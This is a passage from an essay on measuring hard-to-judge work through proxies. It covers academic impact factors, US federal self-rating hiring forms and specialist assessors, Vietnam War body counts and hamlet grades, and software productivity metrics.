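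A more serious objection is that the experts may be wrong. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported an experiment in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and found essentially no agreement between reviewers of the same application. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the sample included no really bad applications, on which reviewers might have agreed more. Outside letters have a similar weakness. UC Merced reports that a candidate's chances depend partly on who happens to write the letters, which the candidate can rarely control.

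In 2013, Adam Eyre-Walker and Nina Stoletzki studied papers that experts had rated after publication and found that two experts' ratings of the same paper agreed only moderately. The experts also tended to overrate papers in journals with high impact factors, and once the researchers allowed for this, the agreement was weak. They concluded that expert ratings, citations and impact factors were all poor measures of merit, but that the impact factor might be the least bad because it reflects review before publication.

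Their findings weaken the case for replacing the impact factor with a single reader's opinion. They also suggest that some readers' judgements already reflect the impact factor. A committee can, however, reduce the noise in judgement by asking more people. If their errors are independent, the average of four readers' ratings has half the typical error of one. Extra effort cannot make the impact factor a better guide to a particular paper. But four readers need four times as many hours, and nobody rewards them for that time.

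### DORA and CoARA

The best-known attempt at reform is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers drafted at the end of 2012. It recommends that institutions not use the impact factor as a substitute for judging individual articles, and that they state clearly that a paper's content matters more than where it appeared. More than 1,400 organisations and 14,000 individuals had signed by 2019, but none of the 129 universities in McKiernan and colleagues' sample had.

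The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of a group that the European Commission convened. Under its 2022 agreement, members promise to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre, and to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor. They must also publish plans for doing so, which makes it easier to check whether a university has acted since signing.

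Evidence that behaviour has changed is limited. Lim and colleagues found that policies covering 11% of candidates explicitly warned against misusing publication metrics. They finished collecting policies in 2023, too early to show much effect from CoARA. In January 2026, *Enhancing equity within the promotions dossier evaluation* still described a system in which clinical academics often get more recognition for publishing in journals with higher impact factors.

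Utrecht University in the Netherlands announced in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion. In an open letter responding to the wider national reforms, more than 150 Dutch academics argued that decisions would become more arbitrary without measurable criteria. Many academics evidently see the impact factor as protection against their colleagues' judgement.

Another approach is to give assessors less to read. Enssib's *Tour d’horizon des politiques d’évaluation à travers le monde* describes the evaluation of a rule that limited applicants to ten publications. Assessors generally welcomed the lighter workload, though some pointed out that a thorough assessment still takes time, and others wanted to keep the full list. The evaluation's recommendations included more detailed guidance on how to judge a publication's quality without relying on publication counts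 and impact factors.

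## US federal hiring: self-ratings in place of expert judgement

The academics on a promotion committee could read the candidate's papers if they took the time. But when US federal agencies hire software engineers, a personnel officer who may know nothing about software has typically been the first to judge the applications.

For most of the past fifteen years, an agency filled a technical post roughly like this:

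1. The agency advertised the job on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment website.
2. Applicants sent in a résumé and filled in a questionnaire about their own skills.
3. A personnel officer compared the résumés with the announcement, looked at the questionnaires, and decided who met the minimum qualifications.
4. The officer applied veterans' preference, a legal advantage for people who have served in the armed forces.
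5. The manager who needed the engineer received a list of the people who had passed, called a certificate, and chose someone from it or nobody.

The U.S. Digital Service's *Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments* describes the third step as the normal procedure in competitive hiring. In *Trust, but Verify* (2026), Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, writes that the questionnaire became the default in 2010. One question he cites asked applicants to rate their software development skills on a scale from "I have no experience" to "I am an expert". Nobody checked the answers. Before 2010, candidates described their skills in long essays, which were also unverified, but somebody at least had to read them.

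Applicants had a reason to exaggerate their skills, and a personnel officer who doesn't know the field can do little more than look for the announcement's terms in the résumé. Veterans' preference made this worse because it applied to everyone who counted as qualified, so a veteran who had overrated their skills could rank ahead of a real expert. The Niskanen Center's *Beyond the Checkbox* reports that 90% of federal jobs relied on self-assessment.

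### Jack Cable's résumé

In 2017 Jack Cable, a 17-year-old, won Hack the Air Force, a contest in which the Air Force paid outsiders to find security flaws in its networks. It paid $130,000 for 207 flaws, according to Defense One's *Meet the 17-Year-Old Who Hacked the Air Force* (2017). Cable found 30 of them, as johnk reports in *Interview with Hack the Air Force Winner, @CableJ*.

Cable then asked about an internship. The Defense Digital Service, a technology team in the Pentagon, spent eight months and about 200 hours of staff time trying to arrange one. Brady, Carter and Ellsworth (2019), three of its staff, describe what happened in *Fighting the Hiring Process Instead of Our Adversaries*. They don't name the applicant, but the age, the contest and the 30 flaws match Cable.

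Personnel officers twice rejected his résumé as insufficient for the grade he needed. He lengthened it to five pages, and an officer then rated him at GS-4, a grade near the bottom of the federal pay scale that paid less than $16 an hour. The next grade up required only some experience with data processing, for example as a computer operator's assistant or a computer salesperson, and the team often pointed out that a year at Best Buy, an electronics shop, would have qualified him.

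The officer had to decide whether building mobile applications with tools such as Angular and Node.js required "a wide range of knowledge of computer requirements and techniques". Brady and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a personnel specialist to know this, so they wrote a memo that matched the résumé to the official standard line by line. The personnel office rejected it, although OPM's guidance encouraged agencies to use outside experts to rate applicants.

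The office lacked expertise, and then turned it down when somebody offered it for free. When Cable was about to accept a job elsewhere, some of the Pentagon's most senior leaders ordered the office to hire him. It hired him at a better rate based on his original one-page résumé, without needing a change in the law.

Brady and colleagues were on one side of this dispute, and the personnel office might explain its refusal differently. The office probably had little to gain from accepting an unusual memo. An officer who makes an exception for someone who turns out to be unqualified may have to justify it, but few people hear about a good applicant who was turned away. Cable's case also involved no self-rating form, so it is evidence about how personnel officers read résumés, not about the questionnaire.

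### *Griggs* and the validation of tests

Federal agencies and private employers both have legal reasons to worry about how they choose workers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required workers who wanted certain jobs to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Black applicants met these requirements much less often than white applicants.

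In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that intent did not matter if a requirement shut out one race and had no significant relation to doing the job. Lawyers call this kind of harm *disparate impact*. Duke Power's requirements were proxies for ability that were easy to check, such as a diploma. *Griggs* therefore gave employers a reason to drop countable criteria they could not connect to the work.

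In 1978 four federal agencies turned this principle into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Officials generally look for adverse impact with the *four-fifths rule*. If 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants pass a test, the second rate is 70% of the first. That is below 80%, so the employer would need to show that the test is valid.

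An employer can do this in three ways. It can show that scores predict performance on the job, that the test is a fair sample of the job's tasks, or that the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job (construct validity). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, counts 34 essential items of documentation for the first method, 19 for the second and 25 for the third. Stressing the burden supports the opinion's argument that the Guidelines are unlawful, but a small employer would clearly struggle to produce this much documentation.

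The Guidelines cover interviews as well as written tests. But studying whether a selection method predicts performance requires scores, which an interview, unlike a test, does not produce automatically. An employer that expects to defend its decisions therefore has a reason to turn judgements into numbers, or at least to write down fixed criteria and apply them to everyone.

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988) strengthened that reason. Clara Watson, a Black employee of a Texas bank, had applied for four promotions and lost each one to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria for promotion and left the choice to its supervisors, who were all white. The Supreme Court held that employees can bring disparate-impact claims against subjective decisions too. Otherwise, an employer could have escaped *Griggs* by replacing its test with a supervisor's opinion.

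However, *Watson* did not require employers to use numbers. Four justices wrote that employers need not always produce formal validation studies, and that a claimant must identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. Under Title VII as amended in 1991, if the claimant does so, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. An employer can defend its use of a specialist's judgement under these rules if the specialist was judging something the job requires.

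### How a consent decree left agencies with a self-rating form

The history of the federal government's entrance examination is the best evidence that legal pressure can produce a worse proxy. From 1974, graduates who wanted one of 118 kinds of professional and administrative job took a written test, the Professional and Administrative Career Examination (PACE). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) called it the most thoroughly researched test in the history of the federal civil service, and said that people who did well on it did better at work. But according to the Justice Department's *Motion to Terminate the Consent Decree* (2025), OPM had compared scores with job performance for only four of the 118 kinds of job.

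Angel Luevano and others sued in 1979, arguing that PACE had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. The government denied breaking the law but settled in January 1981. In the settlement, known as the Luevano consent decree, it agreed to phase out PACE over three years and develop a replacement without adverse impact. OPM abolished PACE at once, though the decree did not require it to.

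The decree's definition of adverse impact was stricter than the four-fifths rule. An exam failed if one group's appointment rate was below 80% of the white rate, or if the difference was statistically significant. Suppose agencies appointed 10% of 10,000 white applicants and 8.5% of 3,000 Black applicants. The second rate is 85% of the first, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But with so many applicants, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so the exam would fail.

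In the meantime, agencies could hire graduates without an exam if they had a grade average of at least 3.5 out of 4 or came in the top tenth of their class. The government thus officially accepted college grades as a proxy for ability. This route did not obviously favour the people who had sued. Payton (2025), in *Luévano Consent Decree determined in 1981 written civil service test unfair*, quotes Luevano as saying that 70% of those who used it were white.

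OPM developed six possible replacements for PACE in the first decade. All of them predicted performance reasonably well, but the most valid also had the greatest adverse impact. In 1990, OPM introduced another exam that combined a multiple-choice test of reasoning with questions in which applicants rated themselves. It included the self-ratings partly because they reduced adverse impact. Agencies rarely used the written exam after the mid-1990s, but some kept a self-rating form with 156 questions. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews federal personnel practices, found the form far less able to predict performance.

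If most applicants can rate themselves as good on a form, scores will tend to differ little between groups, but they will also be of little use in judging any one applicant. An agency that mainly wants to avoid adverse impact may find such a form attractive even if it knows that the scores are a poor guide to ability.

The Justice Department gave this account to persuade a court to end the decree, though it drew on academic research and the Board's reports. The decree also cannot explain how agencies hired experienced specialists. PACE was an entrance exam for graduates, and the self-rating questionnaire became the default across the government only in 2010, as part of a reform meant to improve hiring.

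### Specialists as assessors

In January 2019 OPM and the U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists within the government, began testing a different procedure at two departments. Specialists in the field worked with personnel officers to decide what a new employee would need to know on the first day. The specialists then read the résumés and interviewed the more promising applicants by telephone, in two rounds. Only those who passed counted as qualified, and personnel officers then applied veterans' preference.

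The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) compares the results with earlier hiring at the same departments.

| Department and method | Share of applicants found qualified | Number qualified | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services, usual process | 51% | 124 | 3 |
| Health and Human Services, specialists | 22% | 36 | 7 |
| Interior, usual process | 95% | 73 | 0 |
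| Interior, specialists | 11% | 25 | 13 |

At the Interior Department, the usual process passed nearly all applicants, but the manager didn't want to hire any of them. After specialists assessed applicants, the list was much shorter, and managers selected more than half of the people on it. They made their first selections 11 to 16 days after receiving the lists, compared with a government-wide average of 37 days.

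These differences are too large to dismiss, but the comparison is rough. The Interior Department's earlier figures come from a single round of hiring, and nobody assigned the methods at random. To take part, each department had to provide at least five specialists and have at least five vacancies, so its managers may have been unusually eager to hire. The number of selections is also a proxy, because it measures whether managers liked the candidates. The report has no data on how well the new employees did their jobs.

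The main drawback was the amount of specialists' time the process took. A group of eight to ten could review at most 100 to 200 applications, so both departments closed their job announcements on the day they received the hundredth application, two days after opening. The U.S. Digital Service admits that this favours people who apply quickly or hear about the job in advance. It calculates that the cost per hire would equal the industry average if managers chose six people from a list, and fall below it if they chose more.

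Later rounds suggest that the first results were not due to chance. Across 17 rounds of hiring by the U.S. Digital Service and 42 agencies, specialists found 933 of 6,450 applicants (14%) qualified. Managers selected 406 of those, and 274 people accepted offers.

The pilots also test the legal explanation, because they took place under the existing hiring rules and while the Luevano decree was still in force. The U.S. Digital Service found that agencies didn't know they were allowed to interview applicants before deciding whether they were qualified. Even after the pilots, agencies felt they needed written permission from OPM. They were held back largely by their belief about the law, along with a shortage of time among personnel officers and specialists. Lack of expertise explains why personnel officers screened badly, but the agencies already employed people who could screen well, so they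 did not face Wentworth's problem of having to recognise an expert from outside.

### Changes in the law up to late 2026

The Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024, encourages the new approach by favouring assessments of skill over formal credentials and self-ratings. The Partnership for Public Service's *From the trenches* reports that the main barrier is now agencies' lack of resources to change how they hire, rather than the statute, as one would expect from the pilots.

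The Trump administration has since ended the self-rating questionnaire. In March 2026 OPM expanded a set of standard assessments to cover more than 400 federal roles, and applicants can use the same result for several jobs. Some technical programmes add a commercial test of coding and data science. These changes mostly replace a worse proxy with a better one. The standard assessments measure general skills that nearly every role requires, so they are more like PACE than an interview by a specialist.

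The Luevano decree ended on 1 August 2025. The government had argued that it was unconstitutional, but the court never ruled on that. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Luevano v. Ezell*, the two sides jointly asked the court to end the case, and the plaintiffs agreed that the decree had expired by its own terms. Self-ratings did not necessarily disappear because this legal constraint ended. The same administration attacked both at about the same time, and the pilots had managed without self-ratings six years earlier.

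An April 2025 executive order told agencies to stop enforcing rules based on disparate impact. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions by race. In its view, employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. OPM (2026) then removed the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related.

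Less has changed for private employers. In October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a rule for review that would withdraw its version of the Guidelines. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) notes that current obligations generally remain until such a rule is published and takes effect. Even then, individuals will still be able to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and fourteen state attorneys general have said that this kind of liability remains enforceable.

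Weaker rules would make it easier for an employer to use a good test, but also a bad one. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, Duke Power might not lose today, since a company can nearly always give a plausible reason for wanting staff with diplomas. The EEOC has also withdrawn its 2012 guidance on criminal records, as Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) describes. That anti-discrimination guidance had favoured individual judgement over a simple rule, urging employers to drop blanket bans and let rejected applicants explain their circumstances.

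### Patronage and bias

There is a serious argument for fixed hiring criteria in government, because politicians can use managers' discretion to reward supporters. The Niskanen Center traces federal exams to tests of literacy and penmanship in the late nineteenth-century Customs Service, and credits them with helping to keep political and personal preference out of hiring.

The worry is still current. FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* describes a rule that makes about 50,000 career employees in policy-related jobs easier to dismiss. The rule forbids political discrimination, but Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, fears that officials will use it to replace experts with the president's supporters. Anyone who shares that fear will also hesitate to give managers more discretion over hiring.

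This is a good argument for fixed criteria but a weak one for self-ratings. A questionnaire keeps a manager's unqualified friend off the list only if the friend answers honestly. When 95% of applicants pass, the manager can choose almost anyone. Poor lists can also undermine open competition because, according to the U.S. Digital Service, many managers go to great lengths to avoid the competitive process. An exam that applicants can fail offers much better protection.

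Specialists can have favourites and prejudices too. In the pilots, they had to agree on the criteria before they saw any applicants, and were trained in fair hiring. Personnel officers then checked that each rejection named the skill the applicant lacked. An official told Federal News Network, in *Agencies find higher quality candidates under new Digital Service, OPM hiring pilot*, that no group had suffered an adverse impact. But only 61 people qualified across the two departments, so all but the largest differences between groups could have gone unnoticed.

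The safeguards were weakest in the interviews. To save time, a single specialist conducted each one, and only applicants who passed the first had a second. One specialist could therefore reject an applicant, and the personnel officer who checked the paperwork was not an expert. A second specialist could listen to a sample of the failed interviews, but that would take more time from specialists already struggling with a hundred applications.

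## Body counts in the Vietnam War

US Army units in Vietnam reported counts of enemy dead for years, although no law required the Army to count them and many of its generals distrusted the figures. Federal agencies, by contrast, kept self-rating forms partly because they misunderstood what the law allowed.

In the Second World War, commanders could follow a campaign on a map. In *No Sure Victory*, Daddis (2009) describes how the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, took the town of Carentan on 12 June and captured the port of Cherbourg on 27 June. When they got stuck in farmland soon afterwards, they measured progress in hedgerows. They also counted dead and captured Germans, but territory was the most visible sign of success.

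The Vietnam War had no clear front lines. The United States was defending the government of South Vietnam against the North Vietnamese army and the Vietcong, a communist force from the South. In Operation Attleboro, from September to November 1966, 18 American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions campaigned against a Vietcong division in Tay Ninh province, near Cambodia. American aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of munitions, and the army reported 1,016 enemy casualties. After the first week of November the Vietcong refused to fight and withdrew towards Cambodia. A map of captured ground would have made the operation look like a victory, but the Vietcong returned when the Americans left, and they had never lost their political hold on the province.

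### What the body count was for

Washington never let the military launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, so the generals put much of their hope in attrition, which meant inflicting losses faster than the enemy could replace them:

change in enemy strength = new soldiers − soldiers lost

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, later wrote in his memoir that the counts were meant to show when the war reached a "crossover point", after which the enemy could no longer sustain its losses. The New Republic's *The Vietnamization of Afghanistan* quotes this explanation.

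A strategy of attrition gave the army a good reason to count the enemy dead. But the body count covered only enemy losses, and the American headquarters in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), had poor figures for everything else. Its estimate of guerrillas and militia stayed at 112,760 from May 1966 until October 1967, according to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war. The enemy could also limit its losses by avoiding battle. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that American leaders vastly underestimated the casualties the enemy was prepared to take. Even with a perfect body count, they could not have known how close they were to winning.

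### From the battlefield to headquarters

After a fight, soldiers counted the bodies they could find, and their commander reported the number up the chain of command. For every 100 known dead, MACV, the US command in Vietnam, then added 28, and by 1967 it added 35, to allow for enemy soldiers who would die of their wounds elsewhere or be permanently disabled. At the 1967 rate, a report of 1,000 bodies became an enemy loss of 1,350 soldiers.

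Norman Schwarzkopf commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq. He recalled that people would radio him after a battle to ask for his body count. If he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, so he would eventually give them a number such as 250. Other officers counted civilians who had died in the crossfire. Dallas Owens, a military analyst who had served in Vietnam, told The New Republic that soldiers might count the same man five times.

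Officers who reported few bodies damaged their chances of promotion. Guernica's *Anything That Moves* describes the "production quotas" that many senior officers set for their units. Askonas points out that officers generally held a field command for only six or twelve months. They could not build support for the South Vietnamese government in that time, but they could look for a fight. Douglas Kinnard, an officer who later became a political scientist, overheard a colonel tell a general that the Vietcong were getting harder to find, according to *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013). The general replied that brigade commanders were not getting harder to find, apparently warning the colonel that he could be replaced.

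In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division under Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The gap suggests that the division counted many civilians as enemy dead, although some of the dead may have been unarmed helpers and survivors may have carried weapons away. The officials responsible for *pacification*, the effort to bring the countryside under government control, were furious because the operation had undone years of their work, but the army promoted Ewell.

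The national totals may have been roughly right. Askonas thinks they were off by no more than 15% or 20%, partly because many of the deaths came from artillery and bombing, which the military assessed more carefully. *The War in Numbers* argues instead that troops missed many deaths because they could seldom inspect the places they had shelled or bombed, and that these missed deaths at least roughly balanced the ones officers invented. The US claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers were killed from 1965 to 1972. Vietnam's government later put its side's losses in the whole war at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing, which also looks like a rough estimate.

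If two large errors in the body counts happened to cancel out, the total could help in following the whole war but not in judging a single officer, because a commander who invented 250 bodies would still look better than one who honestly reported 20.

### Kinnard's survey of generals

In 1974 Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. Frank Jones of the US Army War College reports that 64%, or about 111, completed it. Kinnard published the results in *The War Managers* in 1977.

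Of those who replied, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with those on one's own side, a "misleading device to estimate progress". One general wrote that many commanders had sent in false reports to avoid losing their commands, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*.

About 62 generals did not complete the questionnaire, and their answers could have moved the 61% who said that counts were often inflated to anywhere between 39% and 75%. A general could also believe that units often inflated their counts and still find the counts useful. Kinnard later told The Washington Post that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the statement they had agreed to.

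The generals answered the survey in 1974, before South Vietnam fell in 1975, though people often treat it as a verdict on a lost war. At the time, 57% of them thought the South Vietnamese army was adequate and had a better than even chance of holding out. But more than half thought either that the United States should have stopped at sending advisers or that the war had not been worth the effort. Generals this disillusioned may have remembered more doubts about the body count than they had felt during the war, and they had an obvious reason to blame false reports on the officers below them. The survey is good evidence of what they believed in 1974, but not of when they came to believe it or why they had passed the figures on.

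Some commanders were evidently able to ignore the count. HistoryNet reports that Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer he didn't know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". Creighton Abrams, who succeeded William Westmoreland as head of MACV, thought the right measure was the security of the population. But Daddis notes that Abrams never revised MACV's metrics, and Abrams gave Ewell a higher command.

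### The Hamlet Evaluation System

MACV already had a measure of the population's security among the more than 180 metrics it collected. Daddis argues that historians are wrong to describe the body count as the only metric that mattered. Many of the others recorded effort, which was easy to count. In 1964, for example, American advisers judged South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched, so the patrols went where boats were crowded together instead of where the enemy was likely to be.

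The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, aimed to grade every hamlet in South Vietnam on its security and on services such as schools and health care. An A meant that the government had almost eliminated the Vietcong there, and a B or C meant that the hamlet was reasonably secure. In D and E hamlets the Vietcong were powerful at night, and a sixth category covered hamlets they controlled outright.

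| Date | Graded A, B or C | Under Vietcong control |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 40% | 33% |
| January 1968 | 45% | 32% |
| May 1968 | 40% | 35% |
| January 1969 | 60% | 25% |
| January 1970 | 81% | 5% |

The drop in early 1968 followed the Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks that began at the end of January. The grades could therefore go down as well as up, and they were probably more realistic than the body count. But officers whose careers depended on progress in an area often influenced its grades. The South Vietnamese government sometimes did not list a community as a hamlet where it had no officials, so the grades left out some of the worst cases. In January 1969 another 1,668 hamlets had no grade. If none of them was reasonably secure, the share graded A, B or C would fall from 60% to 53%.

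Even in 1970, fewer than 4% of hamlets were rated A, because the policy was to establish at least superficial control of as many hamlets as possible before strengthening control anywhere.

The army's leaders had never agreed whether their main task was to destroy enemy units or to secure villages, and better grading would not have solved that problem. Computers in Saigon processed the grades and other data day and night, but without an agreed goal, nobody could say which of the 180 metrics was the best proxy for success.

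### Porter's thesis and the Army Corps of Engineers

The historian Theodore Porter offers a more political explanation: officials rely on numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement. In the interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter and Florin discuss professionals who would have used their expertise flexibly, and made exceptions, if sceptical outsiders had not been criticising them. More trusted groups can avoid fixed rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how accountants and actuaries in Victorian England fended off standard methods by asking the government to rely on their skill.

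Porter's main example is the waterway planners of the Army Corps of Engineers. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal flood-control projects only if the benefits "to whomsoever they accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter's description of the law as a heroic effort by Congress to control its own bad habits, which presumably included voting for projects in members' home districts.

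The law did not specify which benefits to include. Suppose an irrigation scheme costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to farmers and another $4 million to businesses in nearby towns. It returns 80 cents for each dollar and fails the test if planners count only the farmers, but returns $1.20 and passes if they add the businesses. The Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation projects, counted these secondary benefits. Hufschmidt's *Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes a committee of officials from several agencies that spent four years on a common method. In 1950 the committee recommended counting secondary benefits only as far as the national economy gained, but none of the agencies formally adopted its rules. They did not agree on uniform standards until 1962.

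From about 1940 the Corps also had to defend its figures against electricity companies and railways, which opposed some of its projects. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* attributes the decisive change to the Corps's conflicts with the Bureau of Reclamation and the Department of Agriculture. The agencies could not negotiate a settlement, so they looked to economic theory to justify their methods.

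Because of the 1936 law, the Corps in 2004 still had to use the comparison of costs and benefits as a strict rule for recommending projects, although many economists thought it should only inform such decisions.

### Distrust and conviction in Vietnam

Porter's thesis fits one Vietnam statistic very well. In early 1967, MACV's official estimate of enemy strength was just under 300,000, and it had given that figure to the press. Its own intelligence officers knew the estimate was too low and were ready to raise it in May, but Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change. That summer the CIA pressed for higher figures, and even the lowest estimates MACV's analysts could defend put the total well above 400,000. Phillip Davidson, MACV's new intelligence chief, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total higher than the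 one the press already had.

In October MACV lowered its total for enemy forces to 235,852 by leaving out the militias and political organisers, although its estimates for guerrillas and support troops had gone up. The pressure to keep the total down soon affected the figures for regular soldiers as well. The day after the Tet Offensive began, MACV listed 55,744 troops in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it admitted that the true figure for January had been 93,501.

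Because outsiders were watching, these officers reported a number they did not believe, as the political explanation predicts. Similar worries probably helped to protect the body count, which was part of the same public case that the enemy was weakening. But nobody outside a unit could check how many bodies it had found, whereas a railway's experts could challenge the Corps's assumptions in public. The count therefore offered little protection against officers' bias, because they could make it up.

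The opposing view is that American leaders sought numbers because they believed in them. McNamara had used statistics to manage air operations in the Second World War and had been president of Ford. He liked briefings full of figures and remembered them startlingly well. McCann (2017) argues in *'Killing Is our Business and Business Is Good'* that a business style of running wars, which grew out of the logistics of the Second World War, became part of the American military's identity. The army had used body counts in Korea as early as 1951, a decade before McNamara took office, and its briefings remained heavily statistical long after he left. Ewell, one of the keenest users of the body count, still defended it in a book published in 1974.

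An episode from 1963 suggests that McNamara sincerely trusted statistics, but selectively. That October the State Department's intelligence bureau showed that the war was going badly, using the kind of statistics he trusted. McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again. But by December he was admitting that the war was going badly, and he stopped pressing officials for favourable figures.

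Lack of expertise also contributed to the army's reliance on body counts. Daddis finds that few American officers really knew how to measure progress against an insurgency or understood much about Vietnamese society. Much of the demand for body counts also came from inside the army, where senior officers had to rank commanders whose battles they had not seen. These senior officers needed what Ouchi and Maguire called legitimate evidence, and would have needed it even if the newspapers had trusted them.

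The end of the war provides a rough test of these explanations. By 1972 North Vietnam was fighting a more conventional war, and the United States went back to judging events mainly by how battle lines moved. The public still didn't trust the military, so distrust alone can't explain the earlier reliance on statistics. The lack of a front line must have been a large part of the reason. But most American troops had also gone home, leaving only 24,200 at the end of that year, so far fewer officers were there whose promotion could depend on a body count.

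## Pull requests and AI tokens as measures of engineers

Like the senior officers in Vietnam, software executives have to judge people whose work they seldom see. Few would now defend lines of code as a measure of programmers, but they still have to set budgets, compare teams and sometimes choose whom to dismiss.

### McKinsey's method and the reply from two engineers

In August 2023 the consultancy McKinsey offered executives a new way to measure developers in *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*. It argued that companies measure software development much less than sales or customer operations. It rejected the belief that only trained engineers can assess other engineers, but also warned against simple counts such as lines of code. The measures McKinsey added included the share of time developers spend on coding and testing, how much each person contributes to the team's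 list of tasks, and a score for each person's skills.

McKinsey wrote that nearly 20 companies had used the method, with results such as 20–30% fewer defects reported by customers. It gave no comparison with similar companies that hadn't used it.

The engineers Kent Beck, who created the software development method extreme programming, and Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, replied within weeks. In *Measuring developer productivity?*, they called McKinsey's thinking absurdly naive but took the executives' complaint seriously. Sales staff have individual quotas and recruiters have a number of posts to fill, so chief executives conclude that engineers could have targets too. They are tired of hearing that software is too subtle to measure.

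Beck remembered a meeting at which a sales leader reported that a team had sold $520,000 against a target of $600,000. The sales leader explained why and could say which salespeople had fallen short. The engineering leader reported that the engineering team had shipped one feature and was slightly behind on another piece of work. When people asked about the delay, the answer involved technical problems that the non-engineers in the room didn't really understand.

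Orosz and Beck explain the difference by dividing work into four stages. Suppose a team designs and codes a shorter sign-up form (effort) and releases it (output). Fewer customers then give up halfway (outcome), and the company earns more (impact). A closed sale is already an outcome, and it is usually credited to one salesperson. The extra revenue from a better form is much harder to divide among the people who worked on it. A company can easily credit individuals with effort and output, but these are also the easiest to inflate.

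In one of McKinsey's own examples, a company found that its most talented developers were spending too much time on design sessions and on coordination between teams, so it changed their roles to let them code more. That may have been a good decision, but nobody can tell from a record of hours whether the design sessions were a waste of talent or the best use of it, because a good choice in one session can save other people months of work.

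Orosz and Beck think the right measure depends on who is asking. A hands-on manager can immediately name the best and worst performers on the team and so hardly needs a metric. A chief technology officer who has to dismiss the least productive 10% may be under orders not to involve those managers, even though they can judge the work, and so may use counts that everybody knows are wrong.

For the finance director, the main obstacle is that nobody can easily trace revenue back to a piece of code. Beck's *Bad news* describes a board meeting where sales and engineering both want more money. The head of sales says that each salesperson costs $500,000 and brings in $1 million, so $20 million more will produce $40 million in revenue. The head of engineering mumbles about technical debt. A finance director who learned to read code would still not know what $20 million of extra engineering was worth,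 and the head of engineering may not know either. Lack of expertise therefore explains only part of the demand for a number.

Software had been hard to judge for decades, but the argument intensified in 2023. LeadDev's *What McKinsey got wrong about developer productivity* (2023) connects the urgency to the end of a long period of very fast growth in the technology sector. Engineering departments now had to defend their costs.

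Beck's alternative is for executives to listen. The best ones he worked with used data but also talked regularly to a varied group of people who did the work. This resembles Ouchi's behaviour and clan control, but it takes time that the head of a very large company may not have.

### DORA and SPACE

Software researchers had already tried to replace the single number with several. The DORA metrics take their name from Google's DevOps Research and Assessment team, and they measure how well a team delivers software:

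- deployment frequency, or how often the team releases changes to users;
- lead time for changes, or how long a change takes to reach them;
- change failure rate, or the share of releases that cause a failure;
- mean time to recovery, or how long the team takes to restore service afterwards.

The first two measure speed and the others measure stability, so it is harder to improve the scores by being careless. Suppose a team releases 40 changes a month and 4 cause failures. If it skips its tests and releases 80, and 16 cause failures, its deployment frequency doubles, but its failure rate also doubles, from 10% to 20%.

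DORA measures a team or a delivery system, so it is little help in ranking individuals. It also doesn't measure whether anyone wanted the software, so a team could get excellent scores by smoothly releasing features that no customer uses.

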